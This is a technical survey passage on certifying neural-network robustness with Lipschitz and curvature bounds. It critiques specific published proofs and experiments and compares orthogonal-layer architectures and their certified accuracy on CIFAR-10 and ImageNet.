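For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues differentiate one cell twice. The cell's output is o × tanh(c), where o is the output gate and c the cell's memory. Writing subscripts for derivatives, the product rule gives

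oⱼₖ tanh(c) + (oⱼcₖ + oₖcⱼ) tanh′(c) + o tanh″(c) cⱼcₖ + o tanh′(c) cⱼₖ

They then enclose every factor in an interval. The general formula is right, but some of the specific cases they derive from it drop terms. For example, in a one-unit cell where the new word v affects only the output gate and the old memory c passes through a forget gate fixed at 1/2, the output is σ(v) tanh(c/2), where σ is the sigmoid. The mixed derivative with respect to v and c at zero is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, but the printed formula for this case gives 0, so a tensor computed from it is not a valid bound. They also list limits of 4/3 and 1/6 for the second derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid in the LSTM calculation. Both are √3 times too large, but this error is harmless.

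The bound covers only the last cell in each reading direction, so it does not include the effect of an early word, which reaches the prediction through all the cells in between.

The convolutional formula is simpler. For each filter, let aⱼ be the largest absolute weight with which the filter can meet input j. With tanh activations, the entry limit is

Tᵢⱼₖ = 0.770 × aⱼ × aₖ

For one filter, this matrix has rank one, so its spectral norm is exactly 0.770 times the sum of the squares of the aⱼ. This bound is still far too large, because the limits on different entries come from different inputs. For any one input, the filter's output depends on only one run of words, but the limits have to cover every run that could give the largest response. If a filter spans three words and has 900 weights of equal size, the sum for a 512-word review has 153,600 terms instead of 900, so the converted bound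 is 171 times too large. Bouri and colleagues describe the bound as independent of sentence length, which is true of each entry but not of the norm.

Keeping only the largest response also creates kinks at inputs where the largest response switches from one run of words to another. The slope jumps there, as it does for a ReLU, and the entrywise limits on the second derivative don't account for this jump. Consider the larger of tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) at (0.1, 0). The slope along x₂ is 0, so a second-order bound using the measured gradient would allow a change of at most 0.096 when x₂ rises by 0.5. The actual change is 0.362. The published inequality still holds, but only because its first-order term is sufficient by itself. Averaging the responses instead would remove these kinks, and the paper recommends average pooling along with smooth activations.

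### What the S-GBT experiments measured

Bouri and colleagues add the sum of the entries of T and the GBM penalty to the training loss, and report that this raises "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4 percentage points. This number is the accuracy under three attacks. It is not certified in the usual sense, because nobody checked whether the bound was smaller than the margin for any text. An attack can only show that a text is vulnerable, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

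The comparison with the GBM has a more serious problem. The new figures count only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The GBM figures come unchanged from the earlier paper, which describes its sample as 1,000 random test texts and mentions no such restriction. Multiplying the new figures by the accuracy without an attack puts them on the same footing, if the earlier sample really was unrestricted. Under the PSO attack, this gives:

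| Network and dataset | GBM: no attack | GBM: PSO | S-GBT: no attack | S-GBT: PSO, as published | S-GBT: PSO, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

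On this reading, the GBM does better in all four rows under all three attacks. The 23.4-point gain for the convolutional network on Yahoo! becomes a loss of about 10 points. The published figures support this reading, since ten of the twelve S-GBT accuracies under attack are higher than the accuracy without an attack, while none of the GBM's are.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies that are reason for caution. It lists a gain of 15.8 points for one comparison, but its own figures differ by 22.4. Its search over penalty strengths reports a best accuracy of 82.0% for the BiLSTM on IMDB under the PWWS attack, but the main results give 86.1%. The experiments don't show that limiting second derivatives adds robustness beyond what the GBM already provides, though the penalty may well make networks smoother.

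### A width factor that should not be there

Unfoldings also appear in the proof of a curvature bound for deep networks. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the spectral norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. They call the result normalised curvature. Multiplying a function by 10 multiplies its Hessian and its gradient alike, so this measure barely changes. Their theorem limits a network's normalised curvature by a sum over its layers:

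C(f) ≤ Σᵢ nᵢ × C(fᵢ) × ‖∇f₁‖ × ⋯ × ‖∇fᵢ‖

where nᵢ is the width of layer i. The original main text had no factor nᵢ. The supplement to *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* includes it and calls the difference inconsequential, because training only has to make the curvature small and weights all layers equally. A later version of the main text also includes it. For a guarantee the factor would matter a great deal, since a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has a width of 65,536.

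Bounding a Hessian doesn't require any such factor. As in Singla and Feizi's formula, the Hessian is a sum over layers. Each term is the layer's own second-derivative tensor T, multiplied along its three modes by matrices M₁, M₂ and M₃ that hold the derivatives of the layers before and after it. For unit vectors u, v and w, the vectors M₁u, M₂v and M₃w are at most ‖M₁‖, ‖M₂‖ and ‖M₃‖ long, so

norm of the term ≤ ‖T‖ × ‖M₁‖ × ‖M₂‖ × ‖M₃‖

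For a layer of activations, T has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, which holds each unit's second derivative. The sum of Tᵢᵢᵢaᵢbᵢcᵢ is at most the largest |Tᵢᵢᵢ| times the product of the lengths of a, b and c, however many units there are. The norm of T is therefore the largest |Tᵢᵢᵢ|. Entesari and colleagues' composition rule also has no width factor.

In the supplement, the factor comes from an attempt to make the whole network's gradient appear in the bound, so that dividing by the gradient cancels it. The proof unfolds the tensor into a stack of blocks, one for each hidden unit, that sum to the network's gradient. It then bounds the norm of the stack by the norm of this sum times the size of the output mode. That size is 1 for a single score, but the proof uses the layer's width instead.

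The step fails with either number, because blocks can cancel in the sum without being small. A network with one input and two softplus units shows this:

f(x) = log(1 + eˣ) + log(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 0, the two units contribute slopes of 1/2 and −1/2, so the gradient is zero. Their second derivatives are both 1/4 and sum to 1/2. The normalised curvature is therefore 0.5/ε, which is 500 for ε = 0.001. The theorem's bound, including the width factor of 2, is only 2 × 1 × √2 × 1 ≈ 2.83. No fixed multiple of this bound would hold for every ε, since 0.5/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks.

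The theorem holds when every layer has a single unit, because the gradient is then a product of slopes, with no terms that can cancel. For wider networks, the layer-by-layer argument bounds the Hessian norm but not its ratio to the gradient. Penalising the curvature of the activations and the norms of the linear layers is still a sound way to reduce the Hessian bound. A certificate should use that bound directly, without the width factor and without dividing by the gradient.

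## Training a network to have small norms

Training can shrink both the norms and the gap between a norm and its proven bound, as Singla and Feizi's curvature penalty did. One can penalise the norm measured at the training inputs, penalise a proven bound on it, or build the network from layers whose norms cannot exceed a fixed value.

| Method | Loss term or construction | Extra computation | Supports a guarantee? |
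|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius Jacobian penalty | (λ/2)‖J(x)‖_F² | One backward pass per random projection, then differentiating the result | No |
| Spectral Jacobian penalty | λ‖J(x)‖² | Several rounds of power iteration per input | No |
| Weight-norm penalty | (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖Wₙ‖²) | A round of power iteration per layer and update | Yes, through the product bound |
| Spectral normalisation | Wₖ/‖Wₖ‖ replaces Wₖ | The same | Yes, if no norm is underestimated |
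| Orthogonal layers | Every singular value of Wₖ is 1 | Depends on the construction, often a matrix inverse per update | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Input-Hessian penalty | λ‖H(x)‖ | Several Hessian-vector products per input and rival class | No |
| Curvature-bound penalty | λK | Norms of the weight matrices | Yes |

λ sets the strength of each penalty. The first two rows and the input-Hessian penalty limit derivatives only at the training inputs, so a certificate would still need a separate bound over a region. Such training may make that bound smaller, but the loss does not ensure it.

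### Penalising the measured Jacobian

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* adds a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to the training loss, estimating the norm from one random projection per image. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, which training must differentiate again with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced this method, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s.

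On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the penalty lowered the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Ordinary weight decay lowered the norm to 4.6. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would also lower the norm, without changing any prediction. But the penalised network was more accurate on noisy images and under the PGD and CW attacks, so its decision boundaries must have moved.

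The spectral version first finds the worst input direction v by power iteration, then holds v fixed and penalises ‖J(x)v‖². By Danskin's theorem, holding v fixed still gives the correct gradient with respect to the weights if the worst direction is unique up to sign. The method doesn't provide a certificate, so stopping the power iteration early only makes the penalty less accurate.

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, compared several Jacobian penalties and found little difference between the Frobenius and spectral ones, even though the spectral penalty targets the worst direction. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under a PGD attack was 20.2% with no penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty and 20.0% with the spectral one. Their own penalty raised accuracy to 23.4%. This penalty limits the length of the Jacobian's longest column,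 which is the most that any single pixel value can move the scores.

Even that gain is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack took only two steps. A longer attack would probably reduce all four figures. Tsyganov and colleagues also found that computing the penalty once every few updates kept most of its benefit and added almost no training time.

A penalty on the whole Jacobian can also needlessly penalize changes that shift all the scores equally, since these don't affect the margin. Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by penalizing the gradients of differences between scores.

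### Controlling the weight matrices

The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the Jacobian at every input, so penalising those norms also limits sensitivity between the training points. Yoshida and Miyato's 2017 version, as described by Luo and colleagues, penalises the sum of the squared norms. This also controls the product, since the product of the norms can't exceed 1 if their squares average 1 or less. The extra computation doesn't grow with batch size, because every image in a batch uses the same weight matrices. The growth-bound penalties for text classifiers also use bounds computed from the weights, while JaSMin penalises attention's sensitivity at the training inputs.

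Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the example, both W and V are divided by √2. The margin at (0.5, 0.5) falls from 1.523 to 0.861, but its Lipschitz constant falls by a larger factor, from 2.828 to 1.414. The first-order certified radius therefore rises from 0.539 to 0.609, while the true distance to the boundary stays at 0.707. The gain comes entirely from dividing W, which brings the inputs to tanh closer to zero, where tanh is nearly linear. Dividing V scales the margin and its Lipschitz constant equally, so it doesn't change the radius.

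The usual implementation estimates each norm with a few rounds of power iteration. Power iteration underestimates the norm until it converges, so the normalised matrix can still have a norm above 1, and Brau and colleagues warn that certificates computed this way are unsound. They recommend Gram iteration, which gives an upper bound. It replaces W with WᵀW, then does the same to the result. After k steps, the bound on ‖W‖ is the final matrix's Frobenius norm raised to the power 1/2ᵏ. For a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the bound after ten steps exceeds the norm by at most 0.34%.

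These errors can produce false certificates in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the published software for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* to produce a misleading digit classifier. The software certified it at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of test images, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

Spectral normalisation also tends to shrink too many directions. It sets the largest singular value of each layer to 1, which leaves the others below 1. If every layer halves a direction, ten layers shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. The network can then have small margins even though its Lipschitz bound is 1.

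### How an orthogonal layer works

The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms is not loosened by one layer shrinking what another stretches.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, use a penalty to push weight matrices towards orthogonality:

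(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the final matrices are only approximately orthogonal. But Brau and colleagues point out that one gradient step on the penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both 1/2, is exactly one step of Björck and Bowie's standard orthogonalisation method. Each step changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975.

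If the norm is at most 2, a single such step brings it to 1 or below. An implementation that ends every update with this step therefore has a valid Lipschitz bound even if the matrix isn't yet orthogonal. With power iteration, stopping early makes the bound unsafe.

Other constructions guarantee orthogonality from the start. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to image classifiers in 2021, turns any square matrix θ of trainable numbers into an orthogonal weight matrix Q:

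1. Subtract the transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign.
2. Form I − A and I + A.
3. Compute Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Use Q as the layer's weight matrix, and let training adjust θ by differentiating through these steps.

Take the example's V as θ. Then A has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the inverse of I + A has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). Multiplying by I − A gives a matrix Q with rows

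(−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6)

Both rows have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The construction always works because Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v. By Pythagoras, (I − A)v and (I + A)v have the same length, and Q turns the second vector into the first.

The Cayley transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that it misses those with an eigenvalue of −1, which include reflections. The example's W divided by √2 is a reflection, so a Cayley layer could not reproduce it exactly. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses reflections instead, with the formula

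Q = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

θ can be a tall, narrow matrix. Q reverses vectors in the span of θ's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. This construction needs less memory than many earlier ones and requires no iterative approximation.

The Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. If each of these matrices is orthogonal, the whole layer is orthogonal, provided the image wraps around at its edges. After training, a fully connected layer can store Q and run as fast as an ordinary one, but these convolutional layers still need Fourier transforms for every new input. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, instead builds orthogonal convolutions directly in the image domain and reports a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet-scale training.

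A ReLU activation sets negative values to zero, so it can shrink a vector whose length the orthogonal layers have preserved. GroupSort sorts the values within small groups, which changes their order but not the vector's length. However, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function that has the same constant.

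### Training for a large margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself give useful certified radii. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with this constant that had 85% validation accuracy but 0% certified accuracy. Its loss settings favoured accuracy, so the network classified images correctly with margins too small to certify. Another architecture, trained with settings that favoured robustness, had 71% validation accuracy and 47% certified accuracy.

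The loss therefore has to penalize small margins. Certifying a radius ε for a network with Lipschitz constant L requires a margin m greater than √2Lε. The simplest choice is a hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε − m), which is zero once the margin reaches that threshold. For L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the target margin is 0.2.

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss, so the network must raise that score further above the others to reach the same loss. Dividing the scores by a temperature controls how sharply the loss responds to the margin. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy. The 2025 paper on reflections adds a logit annealing loss, which gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target.

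### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, networks with Lipschitz constant 1 were small because orthogonal layers were slow to train. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided rebuilding each matrix from unconstrained parameters. They start with an orthogonal matrix W and update it by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix:

W_new = W exp(−ηS)

where S is the part of Wᵀ times the gradient that changes sign under transposition, and η is the step size. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. For small steps, they compute only the first three terms of its series, I + A + A²/2 with A = −ηS. At their threshold for using this approximation, the resulting matrix stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. To stop such errors from accumulating, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every epoch.

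LipNeXt also drops convolutions. The paper proves that a small convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways, up or down, and it mixes the channels by applying orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. Its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

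The best CIFAR-10 results follow, with certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii. BRONet is the 2025 network with reflection layers, and AOL is an older design whose layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
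| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

All six networks certify more images at the smallest radius than Entesari and colleagues' best network with a curvature penalty, but the radii are small. A change of length 0.141, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by less than one of its 256 brightness levels.

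Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images generated by a diffusion model raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 to 12 points, much more than the difference between BRONet and LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from data would require ever larger sets.

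On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 0.141 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

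They report a 3-point improvement at the smaller radius. The improvement over the BRONet trained with generated images is only 0.5 points, although LipNeXt did not use such images and might improve with them. The 8-point gain at radius 1 is over LiResNet, a much smaller network.

Width seems to matter more than depth for certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, increasing LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

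Part of that speed comes from bfloat16, a number format that rounds each value by up to 0.4%, which is much larger than the error from shortening the exponential series. Brau and colleagues therefore caution that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation. A strict certificate would have to bound these rounding errors too. They also know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

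### Penalising curvature

Research on curvature penalties began with an observation about adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, noticed that it makes the loss much less curved as a function of the input. They tried to get the same robustness by penalising curvature directly, with the term

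‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss, h is a step length, and z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient. For small h, the difference is approximately h times the Hessian multiplied by z. The method needs one additional input gradient and no Hessian. A finite step also has an advantage for ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere. If the step crosses a kink, the gradient changes and the penalty registers it.

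The penalty covers only one direction at each training point, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. On CIFAR-10, their best network was 41.4% accurate under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks published in 2020, lowered this to 38.5%. The network's robustness was therefore mostly real, but the PGD result had overstated it.

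Mustafa and colleagues replace the single direction with the one of greatest curvature. For each rival class, they penalise the length of the margin's gradient plus a multiple of the spectral norm of its Hessian. The robustness theorem behind the penalty depends on the largest Hessian norm within a ball. To make training feasible, they assume the norm at the centre is about as large, which holds if the margin is nearly quadratic throughout the ball.

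The search for the worst direction v starts from a random vector and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the gradient of ‖Hv‖, rescaling v to length 1 after each step. The resulting estimate can fall well below the true norm, and it becomes less reliable as training reduces the curvature. Suppose all the curvature of the margin for a 784-pixel image lies along one direction. From a typical start, ten steps give about 72% of the true norm if that norm is 1, but only about 13% if it is 0.1. Power iteration would find the norm in this example exactly in two rounds.

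Their results, which they call preliminary, come from tests with two versions of PGD, each with 50 steps and ten random starts. The Hessian penalty did better than Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient penalty on handwritten digits at perturbation sizes above 4. It also did better on images of clothing, although adversarial training did better than the Hessian penalty there at sizes up to 4.

Srinivas and colleagues changed the network itself in 2022. To lower its normalised curvature (the Hessian's norm divided by the gradient's length), they replace each ReLU with a centred softplus:

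(1/β) log((1 + e^(βz))/2)

The modified softplus has a second derivative that, divided by its slope, is always less than β. As β approaches zero, the function approaches the straight line z/2, and as β grows, it approaches a ReLU. An ordinary softplus would grow without limit as β approaches zero, because its value at z = 0 is log(2)/β. Training adjusts β in each layer and penalises large values of β, while other changes limit the Lipschitz constants of the convolutional and normalisation layers.

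On CIFAR-100, these networks had much lower curvature than ordinary ones and about the same accuracy, but low curvature alone barely improved accuracy under attack. Most of the gain came when Srinivas and colleagues also penalised the gradient's length, which brought robustness close to that of adversarial training. The second-order bound suggests that reducing curvature does little against small perturbations if the gradient stays large, because the gradient's contribution is proportional to the perturbation's length r and the curvature's to r².

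The theorem behind normalised curvature fails for layers with more than one unit, so these results are purely empirical. Entesari and colleagues later penalised a proven bound on curvature. Their method is the better choice for anyone who needs a certificate, but it considerably lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks.

### How much should an activation curve?

Every proven Hessian bound grows with the activation's largest second derivative, which suggests making the activation as smooth as possible. Yu, Su and Zhu found otherwise for adversarially trained networks in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used a family of activations with a parameter α that controls how sharply each function bends:

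| Activation | Formula | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | log(1 + e^(αz))/α | α/4 |
| Swish | z/(1 + e^(−αz)) | α/2 |
| Third member | z times the slope of Swish | α |

Multiplying the slope of softplus by z gives Swish, and multiplying the slope of Swish by z gives the third member of the family. Each step doubles the second derivative at zero.

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 50, then measured accuracy under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The three activations gave different accuracy curves when plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, for values below 15. All three peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and the same range worked best with a wider network, two other adversarial training methods, and CIFAR-100. With a largest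 second derivative of 7, Swish reached 54.79% accuracy under attack and 87.24% without one, compared with 51.37% and 85.23% for ReLU.

They explain the lower limit by reduced expressiveness. Below about 4, the activation is so close to linear over the inputs it receives that the network has trouble fitting the data, and accuracy falls even in ordinary training. Above about 10, they argue, the loss function becomes too sharply curved over the weights, which harms generalisation.

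But changing α does not change which functions a network can represent. For every activation in the family, it has the same effect as multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by one factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. It does change which functions the network tends to learn, so the best range for α probably depends on the initial weights, normalisation layers and weight decay.

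The results also call for caution because each setting had only one training run and the measurements of loss curvature came from networks without adversarial training. ELU and GELU have similar largest second derivatives (1.0 and 0.798), but networks using them had accuracies under attack of 43.11% and 51.69%, so the largest second derivative alone can't determine robustness.

The study also doesn't show that more curvature improves certificates. With the same weights, raising the largest second derivative from softplus's usual 0.25 to 7 multiplies Singla and Feizi's bound K by 28. Training for certification should therefore keep K small, though a more sharply curved activation may help a network resist known attacks.

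### When a small norm doesn't mean robustness

Penalizing a network's slope only at the training points can make the network steep between them. Suppose a network has one input and two training points, and its score should be −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A straight line has slope 2 at both points and puts the decision boundary at x = 0.5. The function tanh(100(x − 0.1)) has a slope of less than one millionth at both points, so its penalty is almost zero. The penalty therefore favours this function, although it is less robust because its boundary is only 0.1 from the first point.

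One can check for this by searching for the largest gradient in a ball around each test input, or along the lines between inputs of different classes. In the example, the search would find a slope of 100. Finding a large gradient proves that the problem exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that a penalty on the input gradient may lower its average size but still leave it very large at some of the data points themselves. The 99th percentile of the gradient's size was up to nearly four times that of networks with a penalty on every layer. Reporting high percentiles and the maximum on test data, as well as the mean, reveals these outliers.

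Training can also fail because the scores shrink along with the norm, leaving the decision boundary and every certified radius unchanged. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes this argument about classifiers for graph data and concludes that shrinking the weights can't produce robustness.

Shrinking the scores lowers the norm without improving robustness, but a norm penalty can still help if the loss requires a fixed margin. Training can then lower the norm only by finding a function that achieves the same margin with smaller slopes. In a linear classifier, minimising the weight norm while requiring a fixed margin from every training example gives the support vector machine, which maximises the distance to the boundary. We can check for improvement by comparing the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound for each test input before and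 after training. Robustness has not improved if the norm falls tenfold but the ratio stays the same.

Gradients can also become so small that attacks fail even though the boundary is still close. Multiplying the example's W by 10 leaves the boundary 0.707 from (0.5, 0.5), but the first hidden unit's input rises from 1 to 10, and the length of the margin's gradient falls from 1.188 to about 0.0000002. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² gets zero. A gradient attack on the margin then has no direction to follow. CLEVER can overestimate robustness for the same reason.

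*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The resulting network seemed robust to two gradient attacks, but it failed when the attack used a different softmax temperature.

Several checks can detect flat gradients:

- **Change the attack's objective.** Attacking raw scores or using a different temperature can restore gradients that vanished in the softmax.
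- **Use attacks that need no gradient.** In the example, testing points along a line towards the origin finds the boundary immediately. Adversarial images made for a similar network serve the same purpose on larger classifiers.
- **Increase the perturbation limit.** Once the limit is large enough to turn any image into one of another class, an attack that still fails is not working properly.
- **Compute a region bound.** In the example, the margin's global Lipschitz constant rises from 2.828 to 28.28, so the certified radius falls from 0.539 to 0.071 even though the measured gradient has almost vanished.

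## Judging what a sensitivity bound says about robustness

Interpreting a Jacobian norm or a Lipschitz constant requires a margin. A certified radius already includes the margin, but its meaning still depends on the units, the norm and the changes an attacker can make.

### Why a norm needs a margin

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 0.01 makes its Jacobian norm a hundred times smaller at every input and leaves every prediction unchanged. The margins shrink by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same, as when V was rescaled in the example network. So a smaller norm is not evidence that one network is more robust than another.

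A large margin alone doesn't establish robustness either. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24, so its decision boundary is at least three times farther from the image.

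The scale of the inputs also matters. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network has a Jacobian norm 255 times smaller, and a radius of 0.141 becomes 36.

One way to judge a radius is to compare it with the distance between classes. According to *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier could therefore, in principle, have a radius of half that distance, 2.29, at each of these images. Many papers report a radius of 0.141, which is about a sixteenth of 2.29.

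### Bracketing the true distance

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and any successful attack gives an upper limit. In the example network, the first-order certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.539. If an attack produces a wrong prediction at distance 0.75, the distance to the nearest adversarial example is between 0.539 and 0.75.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the radius can change. *LiST* (2026) gives the relation

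certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

For example, a network called CPL XL classifies 78.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 0.141, Hu and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 64.4%, and *LipShiFT* (2025) lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.3%. If both figures describe the same trained network, its robust accuracy at that radius lies between them. Of all the images, 7.2% are classified correctly until AutoAttack changes them, and another 6.9% are undecided because they withstand the attack but are not certified.

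An undecided image may have an adversarial example that the attack missed, or it may be robust but the bound is too loose to prove it. The width of the gap doesn't show which is true, but more computation can. A longer attack with more starting points may lower the upper limit, and a local bound may raise the lower limit, as it did in the tests of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*.

Adversarial training can make a network hard to fool without providing a certificate, so high accuracy under attack doesn't establish how robust the network is. Conversely, an input's distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. Brau and colleagues therefore treat robustness and certifiability as independent properties.

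Both limits must use the same norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports how BRONet, which has Euclidean certificates, withstands attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. It compares BRONet with STAPS and SABR, two methods that train for certificates in largest-coordinate length:

| Network | Accuracy | Largest pixel change | Under attack | Certified |
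|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 79.8% | 2/255 | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 2/255 | 68.8% | At most 42.5%, by conversion |
| SABR | 52.0% | 8/255 | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 8/255 | 21.0% | Not reported |

Changing all 3,072 input values by 2/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 0.435. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424, so converting its Euclidean bound can certify at most 42.5% accuracy against such changes. That is at least 26 points below its accuracy under attack, compared with a gap of 3 points for STAPS. Much of BRONet's gap probably comes from the conversion, since BRONet was more accurate than STAPS under attack. At 8/255, however, the attack results show that BRONet is less robust than SABR.

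### Do Lipschitz bounds limit what a network can learn?

In 2018, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* argued that the usual bounds restrict networks too much to give strong certificates. It did not claim that strong certificates are impossible. It constructed a function with a small Lipschitz constant that classifies every training image correctly, with a radius of half the distance between classes. The objection concerned the networks and bounds in use at the time, and it has four premises:

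1. A certificate depends on a computed bound k, not on the true Lipschitz constant. A large radius therefore needs margins that are large compared with k.
2. The networks use ReLU activations, and k is the product of the layers' norms.
3. In such a network, k limits how much the slope can vary along a line through the input space. Add up all the changes in slope along the line, then add the absolute slopes at its two ends. For norms based on the largest coordinate, the total is at most 2k. The total is 2 for a straight line of slope 1, a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm, and a ReLU never increases it.
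4. Good classifiers need slopes that vary more than this allows.

The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero and has absolute value 1 at both ends, which adds up to 4. Any ReLU network that computes |x| therefore has k of at least 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. For sin(x), whose true constant is also 1, no finite k is enough.

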